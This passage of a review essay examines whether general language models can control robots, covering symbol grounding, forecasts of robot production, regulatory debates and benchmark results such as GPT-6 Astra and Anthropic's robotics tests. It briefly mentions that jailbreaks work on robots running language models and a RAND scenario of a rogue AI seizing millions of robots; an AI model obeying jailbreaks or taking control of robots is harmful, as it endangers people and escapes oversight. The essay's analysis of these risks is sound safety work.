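The most striking evidence for inheritance comes from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested it, without changing its weights, on 12 benchmarks and eight configurations of real robots, including single arms, pairs of arms, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. For most benchmarks, Astra first studied recorded demonstrations and produced notes, reference movements and short programs to use in the test. It matched or beat the best published results on most of the benchmarks. On the real robots,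 its success depended heavily on the task. It was good at picking things up from a table but had trouble with soft objects and precise contact.

This is close to what supporters of a general model hope for, but Astra had help from demonstrations and other systems. The demonstrations were less useful when the test tasks differed from them. Astra performed worse when it set joint angles directly than when it set where the hand should go and other software controlled the joints. On the humanoid, a separate fast controller handled the walking.

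Speed is one reason for this division of labour. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports simulated tests in which 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, at about 40 seconds each. The calls took almost three hours in total, so the team had to keep pausing the simulation. For now, one general model can direct many bodies as long as each body has its own software for fast movements.

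### Thinking without senses

Brooks thought that symbols mean nothing to an agent without contact with the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this worry its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains symbols with more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Codebreakers can decipher ancient scripts, but only because they already have a language and experience of the world. Harnad added that access to all of Chinese literature would not help.

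His solution was to connect some words directly to perception. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and who learns that "zebra" means a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra without ever having seen one. Most words could get their meaning indirectly like this, as long as some are tied to the senses.

Critics of language models have used the same idea to argue that the models can't think, on the grounds that thought requires senses and language models have none. David Chalmers (2024), a philosopher at New York University, rejects the claim that thought requires senses in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He asks whether there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think but have never had any senses, including a sense of their own bodies. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described an early version of the idea, a floating man who comes into existence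 in mid-air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, and is still aware that he exists.

Chalmers starts from the fact that we can coherently imagine a pure thinker, such as a mind that does nothing but arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that whatever we can coherently imagine is possible unless we find a specific reason why it isn't, such as a discovery that all thought depends on sensing. He considers the main candidates for such a reason and finds that each applies to some thoughts but probably not to all. For example, some psychologists believe that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Similarly, some thoughts may involve the body, but there is little reason to believe that they all do.

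He doesn't claim to have proved that pure thinkers are possible, and he leaves open whether today's language models think. He also accepts that pure thinkers could reason about mathematics, causes and abstract physical theories but could not fully grasp redness, walking or dancing, or know how to ride a bicycle. Language would help a good deal, because a thinker that could read could think about Barack Obama or water through other people's use of those words, which is connected to the man and the substance. It would still have only a partial grasp of colours and bodily actions.

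These exceptions matter more than the rule for a robot, because its job is closer to riding a bicycle than to proving theorems. Chalmers answers that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt text-trained models to bodily action with a little extra training. He infers that there is no huge gap between a language model's knowledge of facts and the know-how of a model that controls a body. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support him, because pretrained models adapted far better than untrained ones. But the adaptation worked well only when it changed how the models processed images.

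The best reply from those who think symbols need grounding is about ability as well as meaning. Harnad complained that many researchers treated thinking as a self-contained module that engineers could later connect to cameras and other devices. He thought this badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the things that symbols refer to. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that borrowing meaning from human authors lets language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. If that is right, the borrowed meaning should be weakest where people have written least, such as on how a good grip feels.

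This reply counts more against the hand-written symbolic programs of 1990 than against current models. Harnad himself suggested using neural networks to connect names to sensory images, and vision-language models do something similar. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers pointed out that VLAs have elements of both sensory and bodily grounding. Even Harnad's claim about Chinese literature is disputed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts Søgaard's argument that models can probably learn what words refer to from raw text, because patterns in how words occur together are stable across languages.

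Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a middle position. Like *Intelligence without Robots*, they think a software environment can be enough, provided it responds consistently to what the system does. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That is a reasonable defence of software agents, but it doesn't support the case for robots, which need physical intuition for most of what they do. Chalmers's argument is similarly limited, because it removes an objection to building robots around language models, but reasons to expect this to work have to come from evidence like the Astra tests.

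### What the general-model view predicts

In 2024 Eric Jang, who then led AI at the humanoid maker 1X, argued that general intelligence should arrive in software and in robots at roughly the same time, because developers of language models and of robots face the same engineering problems. Both have to store and search enormous logs, judge whether a model can handle a situation, foresee the consequences of an action, and get systems to improve from their own experience. He expected robotics to have a sudden breakthrough like ChatGPT's.

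This forecast came from someone who was building humanoids for a living, and it doesn't account for the fact that two fields can share engineering problems and still have very different amounts of data. The Astra tests partly support his forecast, since a model that OpenAI built for general use could direct robots. But the testers concluded that it was still too slow and expensive for practical use.

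The general-model view also leads to two predictions that are easier to check. The first is that adapting a model to a new body should take little time and data. Parada reports that Google's smaller VLA can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape, sensors and joints are very different. But the same announcement calls the transfer of skills between bodies "incredibly difficult". Going from one pair of arms to another is also a smaller step than going from arms to a humanoid. It would count against the prediction if unusual bodies kept needing large datasets of their own.

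The other prediction is that robots should become more capable as general models do. Yu and colleagues tested this by attaching an action network of the same design to vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, and training it on the same demonstrations. The largest model had the best average on every simulated benchmark. On one set of tasks, it did slightly better with 10 demonstrations per task than a 2-billion-parameter model did with 50, as one would expect if general knowledge can substitute for robot data.

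The improvement was uneven, though. On kitchen tasks with 100 demonstrations each, the models with 2 to 32 billion parameters all succeeded between 43% and 46% of the time, and only the largest model did better, at 55%. That model came from a different family and received more than twice as many input tokens for each observation, so its size may not explain the whole gain.

The researchers, some of whom work at the robot company Galbot, then had a real two-armed robot plug in a phone charger. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts with the largest model and four of ten with a 2-billion-parameter one. With a third model, much smaller than the largest but already trained on a lot of robot data, it succeeded in eight. Ten attempts are too few to separate eight from nine, but the result suggests that training on robot data can make up for a large difference in size, which a regulator who knew only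 how capable the general model was would have missed.

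## Four views on how soon robots need rules

Regulators who can't judge a robot from its model alone have to test real machines, so they need to know how long they can wait for those machines before setting rules. Some people expect robots to spread suddenly once AI is capable enough, while others expect them to spread slowly however capable AI becomes. On policy, one camp wants governments to act now because their institutions are slow, and another wants them to rely on existing law until there is better evidence.

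### Robots could spread suddenly

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) make the case for a sudden spread in *The industrial explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They assume that AI has already multiplied the supply of thinking, and describe three stages in which the supply of physical work could then grow. First, AI systems direct human workers, who still do everything that needs hands. Then robots take over the physical work, and automated factories build more and better robot factories. Finally, nanotechnology, which builds machines at the scale of molecules, could make the amount of physical labour double within days.

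Growth would be explosive because robots, unlike cars, could build the factories that make them. The more robots there are, the faster their number would grow. If the number doubled every year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years, and half of that billion would arrive in the final year. A government that waited until robots were common would have very little time left to set rules.

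This only works if robots can do nearly all of the work, including mining, transport and repairs. If people still had to do a tenth of it, robots could raise output about tenfold before the shortage of people limited further growth. The robots may also look nothing like people. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* predicts that AI will transform manufacturing but dismisses as cartoonish the idea that humanoids will simply replace factory workers. In that case, rules written for humanoids would not cover much of the change.

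In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates how far the price of humanoid robots could fall as production grows, without relying on robots to build robots. He starts with a price of about $100,000 per humanoid and production of perhaps 10,000 a year. The cost of solar energy has fallen by about 20% each time production doubled. If humanoids followed the same pattern, a thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would reduce the price to about 11% of its starting level (0.8¹⁰), or roughly $10,000.

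At that price, a robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour in hardware. Maintenance would roughly double that, and electricity would add three cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects this to become negligible within six years as algorithms get more efficient. Each would then cost less than a dollar an hour, and he thinks buyers might want a billion robots a year.

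Todd thinks converted car factories could supply the robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each comes to 135 billion kilograms of machinery. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so factories half as efficient at making robots by weight could produce close to a billion a year. Todd says the conversion could take less than five years, noting that car companies switched to making tanks and planes within a few years during the Second World War.

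Weight is a crude way to compare a car with a robot, because much of a car is pressed steel, while a humanoid needs dozens of small motors and gearboxes. Todd suggests that some type of sensor might also become the bottleneck. He calculates that if manufacturers can't convert car factories, production would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion, even if it doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in history. One LessWrong commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed that production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. All these estimates assume robots that can replace human workers, and Todd accepts that today's can't.

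### Robots could spread slowly

Rodney Brooks doubts that robots will have useful hands any time soon. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he criticised Figure’s and Tesla’s announced plans to teach humanoids manual skills mainly from video of people at work.

The plan's supporters reason that learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, so it should work for hands too. Brooks replies that engineers in all three fields started from signals that people already knew how to record. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Cameras preserve what people need to recognise a scene, and writing preserves language. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. A video of someone threading a needle shows where the fingers go but not what they feel.

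A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a demonstration from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

She did manage it in the end, though, and she had just lost a sense she had relied on all her life. A robot that never had touch might learn to use other information instead. One of Brooks's readers made roughly this point, and another mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work or nursing requires. He added that he was criticizing training with ordinary cameras alone, a narrower claim than his title suggests. Figure has since put touch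 sensors in its robot's fingertips, so it seems to accept part of his argument. GPT-6 Astra's trouble with soft objects and precise contact also fits his argument.

Brooks sees walking as a separate obstacle. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, so its limbs carry about eight times as much energy at the same speed. If it falls, those limbs can seriously injure someone. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid, and he doesn't expect anyone to certify one for spaces shared with people until somebody designs a safer kind. A commenter who apparently works on Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its fenced-off area in a factory, but Brooks was unconvinced. If he is right, existing safety rules will slow the spread of humanoids.

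Even robots that work well may take a long time to spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea needs 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes another 20 years or more to scale up, and hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the whole economy, such as electrification and container shipping, needed more than 50 years of continuous deployment. Brooks heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987 and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

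Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* discusses a similar case, a company whose robots already worked six years earlier. The company had grown a lot since then, but its robots still weren't everywhere. The speaker guessed that the robots needed more engineering to be reliable and people to maintain them, and that the business wasn't very profitable.

In 2018, Brooks predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In 2026, he still knew of no solid demonstration of even one of these tasks. But he has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

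When a reader suggested that technologies now spread faster than they used to, Brooks answered that people always think their own time is special. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't refute Davidson and Hadshar, who ask what happens when AI and robots build the factories and service the machines. In all of Brooks's examples, people had to do this work.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* addresses this more directly by asking which parts of robotics even a superintelligent AI couldn't solve by thinking. An automated researcher can test a better language model inside a computer, but it needs a real robot to test a better robot, which is slower and more expensive. Even a perfect control program would be limited by the hands available. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms in each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand, a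 well-known five-fingered design, only 4. The essay also describes one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94.

Better robot hands will probably need new materials. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds projects on electronic skin, artificial muscles and joints with fewer gearboxes. AI could suggest designs, but somebody has to make the samples and test whether a sensor survives a month of intense use. How much this slows robotics depends on how good simulations become, because an AI that could simulate materials accurately enough would need few physical tests.

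One reader of the essay reasonably replied that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so a very powerful AI should be able to do the same without dedicated robotics research. GPT-6 Astra already does something like this, although too slowly for practical use. But a skilled operator can't make a robot's hand stronger or more sensitive. The reply makes a sudden spread of moderately useful robots more plausible, but it gives much less support to a sudden spread of robots that could take over every physical job.

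### Institutions are slow, so governments should act now

The argument for acting now doesn't depend on robots spreading quickly. Liu accepts that they may spread more slowly than AI models improve, because buyers need capital, safety certificates and new ways of working. But he worries that governments will be slower still, and he divides this governance lag into three parts. Observational lag is the time before a government can reliably see where robots are working and what effect they have. Institutional lag is the time between a verified warning sign and a substantive response, such as a formal review. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers and regions that lose out.

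Observational lag is the easiest to see today. Official statistics show that Chinese factories installed 295,045 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, but they don't show which robots run general AI models or which tasks they have taken over. In a warehouse, for example, robots might start moving the goods while the same people keep picking, packing and checking them. Employment figures would stay the same even if the workers' hours fell.

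Liu proposes that companies using a lot of robots report regularly, and that each supplier have duties in proportion to what it controls. He also wants reviews that start when certain figures cross a threshold, and funds that automatically support affected workers. For example, a review of a warehouse operator might start if its robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. These numbers are only illustrations, and Liu admits companies could game them. The reports seem the most useful part, because governments would need that information however fast robots spread.

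Liu concentrates on jobs and market power, while Perlo and colleagues cover a wider range of harms. They sort them into four groups:

- Physical harms include accidents and deliberate attacks. Researchers have shown that "jailbreaks", which trick a language model into ignoring its safety rules, also work on robots that run one.
- Informational harms include spying and misinformation. A robot that moves around a home can record far more than a fixed camera.
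- Economic harms include lost jobs, greater inequality and the concentration of power in the hands of whoever owns the robots.
- Social harms include discrimination, unclear responsibility for accidents and people's emotional dependence on robots.

Perlo and colleagues find that existing policies deal best with physical and informational harms and barely address economic ones. They recommend more safety research, industry standards, clearer liability and plans for large-scale job losses. They also want mandatory certification before robots go into use, which could legally restrict each robot to the kind of place its makers designed it for. They consider it unrealistic to expect laboratories that now check materials and locks to evaluate autonomous robots for certification.

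They reject the objection that safe language models would be enough to make robots safe, because some risks come from combining a model with a body and a setting. They concede that limited batteries and processing power give designers more time, which is another reason someone can call for early action without predicting that robots will spread suddenly.

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry most that a hostile state or a rogue AI might take control of millions of robots that people already own, through a software update or a shared security flaw. The danger depends on how many kinds of task the robots can do. A hacker could do little with a robot vacuum cleaner, but could use a humanoid to do much of what a human intruder could.

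The RAND researchers therefore want designers to give each robot only the abilities it needs for its job. They also list possible rules, such as allowing software updates only through a wired charging station, limiting speed and grip strength, and blocking most wireless connections. Another would ban robots' control systems from using artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They argue that there is still time to set such rules, but that it will run out as robots spread and people get used to them.

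Some of these rules would already be awkward to apply. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so a robot that used it would need an exception from the limits on wireless connections. A ban on AGI would need a legal definition of AGI, and people still disagree about how to define it. The researchers admit that there are few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" options, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. Yet they think policymakers are unlikely to regret starting early. These views are consistent if starting early mainly means setting up institutions and security standards and leaving most bans for later.

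The time to set rules early is already running out for home robots. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a home-suitable humanoid for $4,900, far below Todd's figure of $100,000, although it is a small model. US regulators wrote the existing rules with robot vacuum cleaners and robot arms in mind.

### Existing law may be enough for now

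People who would rather wait think existing law already covers most of the harm robots could cause, and that a bad rule is hard to undo. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US policy institute, recommends applying general laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI while gathering evidence. It says this preserves the "option value" of waiting. A government that waits can still regulate later with better information, but companies can't get back what they spent complying with a mistaken rule.

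Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, made a similar argument to a US House committee, listing the powers authorities already have over AI, including product recalls and the law on defective products. Robohub's *Problems with Precautionary Principle-Minded Tech Regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission*, an older piece, argues more generally that governments should permit new technology unless a thorough cost-benefit analysis shows a clear need for immediate restrictions.

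If a humanoid fell on a child, for instance, the family could sue the manufacturer and a regulator might order a recall. Both would come only after the injury, and it might not be clear whom to sue if one company built the robot and another updated its software. But the prospect of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to be careful from the start.

Early rules can also go out of date quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* warns that legislators tend to define robots by their shape because they have no good measure of autonomy. Even the international standard on robot vocabulary offers little guidance on this. Proxie, a robot now on sale, could count as a mobile robot, a collaborative robot or a humanoid. Brooks expects that within 15 years people will use the word "humanoid" for machines with wheels, suction cups or three arms, so a law about two-legged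 robots might then cover very few of the machines called humanoids. But legislators could avoid this problem by writing rules about what robots can do, so it is not by itself a reason to wait.

The best evidence that early rules can be costly comes from Europe. The EU's AI Act originally applied to AI safety functions in machines that the Machinery Regulation already covered. The VDMA, which represents German machine builders, wanted the Machinery Regulation to govern them instead. Its deputy director, Hartmut Rauen, complained in PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* that the Act was causing uncertainty and delaying the use of AI in industry. According to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), ending the requirement to assess machines under both laws saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association whose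 members benefit from the change, and actual savings could be much smaller, but paying for two assessments of the same machine is wasteful.

The EU did change the law, and since 27 July 2026 the Machinery Regulation has been the main framework for these AI functions, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). However, Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* points out that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI-specific safeguards into the regulation. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but these can't guarantee workers any protection that the law doesn't. Removing the duplication may therefore have left workers without AI-specific legal safeguards for up to two years.

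Competition with China gives Americans another reason to be wary of new costs. ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026) cites figures showing that Chinese companies made nearly 90% of humanoid sales in 2025 and American companies less than 5%. Vermeer and colleagues also worry about Chinese dominance, but conclude that the United States needs both security rules and a stronger robot industry.

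It is less clear that regulation generally holds back innovation. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) describe the evidence from Europe as mixed, but find more consistent evidence that uncertainty about rules discourages investment, especially by small companies. That is a problem for those who want to wait, because companies that expect a rule but don't know what it will require face this uncertainty.

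### How a slow forecast can support early action

A simple calculation shows what the choice between acting and waiting depends on. Let p be the probability that a rule turns out to be necessary. If a government acts now and the rule proves unnecessary, it wastes an amount c. If the government waits and the rule proves necessary, the delay costs an amount d in injuries, recalls and redesign. On average, waiting is better when

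pd < (1 − p)c

If p is 0.2, for example, waiting is better unless d is more than four times c. Supporters of waiting usually stress how large c is, and supporters of early action stress how quickly d grows as robots spread. The forecasts matter because they affect d. A year's delay does little harm if lock-in is decades away, but it could do a great deal of harm during an industrial explosion.

Brooks's forecast therefore seems to favour waiting, but governments also need time to make a rule. If lock-in were 15 years away and a rule took 10 years to write and enforce, a government would have only 5 years to spare. So someone can agree with Brooks about robots and with Liu about institutions. Someone can also expect a sudden spread and still oppose detailed rules now, because they think future robots will be too different from today's for anyone to write good rules for them yet.

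c also depends on the rule. A duty to report where robots are working is a fairly light burden and easy to repeal, and it would produce the evidence that supporters of waiting say they want. Banning general-purpose robots from homes would do far more harm if it proved to be a mistake. The two camps could agree on reporting and still disagree about bans.

### The main cruxes

Much of the remaining disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could help answer:

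- Predictability: can testers tell what a robot will do from the model that runs it? The more they can tell, the safer it is to wait.
- Transfer: how easily do skills learned on one body carry over to another? Easy transfer would make the RAND researchers' fears more serious, because one update could give new abilities to many kinds of robots at once. If each body needs a lot of training of its own, regulators could deal with one type at a time.
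- Pace: how quickly are robots getting better at physical work? Brooks's forecast relies on touch remaining difficult, and the shortage of robot data that Goldberg described supports it. Rapid progress with soft or slippery objects would be strong evidence against it.
- Time to make rules: how long does it take to get from a proposal to a rule that someone enforces, including the time to write standards and set up testing laboratories? If governments could adapt existing law within a year, there would be much less reason to start now.
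- Spread: how fast could manufacturers build robots and customers put them to work? Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, study this using past industries, factory construction times and the supply of components. If production could reach a billion a year within five years, as Todd thinks possible, a law that took six years would come too late. The same law would have 11 years to spare if production took 17 years to get there, though lock-in could come well before production reached that level.

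## Can a robot's abilities be predicted from the model that runs it?

Most AI safety testing happens before release and is based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that this assumption is getting weaker. They point out that people can make a finished model much more capable by giving it more time to think, better software tools or restricted data. They think giving it a body may become another way to do this.

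### Embodiment gain

Goemans and colleagues use "embodiment gain" for the improvement in capabilities from connecting an AI model to sensors and motors. This gain makes tests of the model alone less informative, because the developer can't try every body that customers might connect. A tester can ask a chat model how to disable a smoke alarm, but whether the model could disable one with a robot's hands depends on the robot, which another company may not have built yet.

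Faults that are only annoying in a chatbot can be dangerous in a robot. If a chatbot wrongly states that a stove is off, a person can check, but a robot that makes the same mistake might put a tea towel on it. The researchers therefore want model developers to work with hardware manufacturers, and want the companies in a robot's supply chain to coordinate their safety measures.

By definition, any plate a robot picks up counts as embodiment gain, because a model without a body can't pick up plates. The size of the gain therefore matters less to regulators than whether testers could have predicted it from the model.

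Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what anyone can build with it. They accept that many of the most impressive AI systems use models at or near the frontier, and they want to add to model testing rather than replace it. But their policy paper doesn't measure embodiment gain. The most detailed measurements so far come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

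### Twelve models and several bodies

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of 12 language models from five providers. The simplest bodies were a pendulum, a one-legged hopper and a new pinball-like game called TwinFlipper, in which the model controls flippers to keep a ball in the air. The others were a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 and a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29. Almost all the tests were in simulation, with a few informal trials on a real Go2.

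The researchers also varied how the models controlled these bodies:

- In direct control, the model chose the forces or torques itself, one step at a time. On the arm it chose the next movement of the gripper.
- In code control, it wrote a Python program that turned sensor readings into motor commands, and the program then ran without it.
- In reinforcement learning, it designed the reward and the neural network, trained a new controller and put that in charge of the robot.
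- In supervision, it gave instructions to a controller that somebody else had already trained, for example to walk forward at a certain speed.

Each model received a composite score between 0 and 1, averaged over most of the bodies and tasks. Claude Opus 4, one of the older models, scored lowest at 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview scored highest at 0.389. Scores varied greatly between tasks.

The humanoid was the hardest body to control. No model got it to stand up from a collapsed pose, although newer Claude models were better at keeping it balanced when it started upright. Several models could write a program that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, about the length of the test. But when the robot could start on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

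The arm's tasks came from a set of simulated kitchen jobs, such as putting a plate on a stove. Each model made 200 attempts with direct control, and success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, or 11 successes for the best model. Newer models got further before they failed, and were much more likely than older ones to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it.

The models did far better when they supervised a trained controller. On the arm, the controller was MolmoAct, a VLA, which proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. Even older models then completed a meaningful share of the tasks, but they all did worse than MolmoAct alone because they kept overruling its good suggestions.

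Supervision was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do alone. A few models completed some of them, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Each model made only 36 attempts, so these results are suggestive at best.

### Why the same model looks weak or strong

Speed is the most obvious reason. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time requires a command about every 12 milliseconds. Without extra reasoning, the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. At that rate, a humanoid would fall before the second command arrived. The models would have to be roughly 200 to 400 times faster.

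The researchers therefore paused the simulation in the direct-control and code-control tests while the model computed its next command. This made the tests easier than controlling a real robot, which can fall while the model is computing. The models still couldn't make the humanoid stand up, so speed isn't the whole problem. They have to coordinate 29 joints, and a small error in one can tip the body over unless the next command corrects it.

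A program or a trained controller takes over the fast corrections, so the model can do work it is better at. Writing a balancing program takes knowledge of physics and code, and the web has plenty of both. The arm's simulation ran without pauses, because an arm on a fixed base can wait while the model thinks. The model can also usually try again after a mistake.

Models can still get lost when another program does the walking. Berman and colleagues gave them eleven navigation tasks with the Go2, such as finding a marked table or getting through a maze. Adding a compass reading to the camera image improved every model configuration they tested. For the arm, they added a small cursor that the model could move around the camera image to look up what was at that point and how far away it was. On ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate with direct control from 6% to 32%. The model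 and the arm were the same, so a tester who hadn't thought of the cursor would have underestimated the robot's abilities by a factor of about five.

The trials on the real Go2 had similar problems. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small bin to the left of a crosshair on its camera image and concluded that it was out of the way. The robot walked into it, caught its leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door. No model managed to walk the robot once around the office hallway.

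The ranking of the models also changes with the method of control, so regulators can't allow for these differences by making the same adjustment for every model. GPT-5.4 did relatively poorly with the other ways of controlling the simple machines, but it was the only model that consistently trained a good controller for TwinFlipper. Mythos Preview was the best at direct control of the arm, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 when supervising MolmoAct on familiar tasks, because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

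Models may not do best with higher-level controls. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests that the data company Toloka ran with GPT-6 Astra and a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two tests when it chose movements from camera images, but only 25% of the time on the easier one when it had to choose from a list of preset motions using text descriptions. This is probably because the descriptions left out details that Astra could have got from the images.

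Changing the control software can make a large difference on real robots too. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports an experiment by the evaluation firm Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let Astra adjust the speed of movements and send several commands in each response. It succeeded in all ten attempts and typically took four minutes, while the average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13 per attempt.

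These results support testing whole systems, but they are weaker evidence that bodies are special, because the performance of models without bodies also depends on the system around them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, in one software framework and 62.7% in the test's standard framework. Some of the apparent gain from embodiment may therefore come from better software around the model.

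The body also matters, separately from the model. Several models could write a program to balance a four-legged robot, but none could write one that made the humanoid stand up. These results fit the weak embodiment claim that bodies change which tasks are easy.

### A humanoid that could walk but not do laundry

In an earlier test, *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at the company Andon Labs (October 2025) measured how well language models could direct a robot vacuum cleaner on everyday errands. The test covered only planning and deliberately left out the fine movements that a VLA would handle. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble planning a series of movements through space and understanding what people wanted. Models with extra training for reasoning about the physical world did no better, so a tester couldn't have assumed from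 this training that a model would do well.

A year later, models could do a good deal with a much more complicated body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine models on a simulated Unitree G1, the same type of humanoid that Berman and colleagues had used. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts per task, in rooms with new layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

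In Anthropic's tests in July, no model could get the G1 off the floor. In Artificial Analysis's tests in November, all nine models walked it to its goal in every navigation attempt without disturbing any packages. The November models were newer, but the difference is probably mainly due to the controls. Laurente-Ticong explains that the models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Artificial Analysis therefore measured how well a model can direct a humanoid when something else handles balance. Its results don't contradict Anthropic's finding that language models can't control a humanoid without a trained controller.

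Astra's 61 successes were also spread very unevenly across tasks. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, but in only 21 of 60 attempts (35%) at the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

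Grasping was the recurring problem. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

### What a general score leaves out

Two models with the same scores on general AI tests can differ widely in how well they control a robot. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 identical scores of 53 on its general index. They also tied on its coding index, which makes them an unusually good comparison because the models in the humanoid test worked by writing code. On that test, Astra scored 46.1 and Fable 5.1 scored 29.1, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. The difference must come from abilities that the general tests don't measure well, perhaps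 spatial reasoning.

Even a single score for robotics can be misleading. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked at how GPT-6 Astra briefly came top of RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that needed some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. It was much worse at tasks that needed precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack, where models trained specifically for robots did better. Astra came first because enough of the tasks tested general knowledge, and a couple more precision tasks could have changed the result.

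Simulated tests of the complete robot can still miss failures that occur in the real world. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes a project in which AI agents wrote and improved the control software for robot arms. Three agents solved the task of pushing a T-shaped block into position in simulation. Two of them then failed with the real robot, which the researchers blamed on variations in friction and in how the robot and the block moved.

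Robot companies have many similar stories. Understanding Robots mentions a walking robot from Fauna Robotics that could handle almost every floor but not one very high-friction carpet. Some of Agility Robotics' older machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had bent out of position over time, a fault that testing the AI model would not have revealed.

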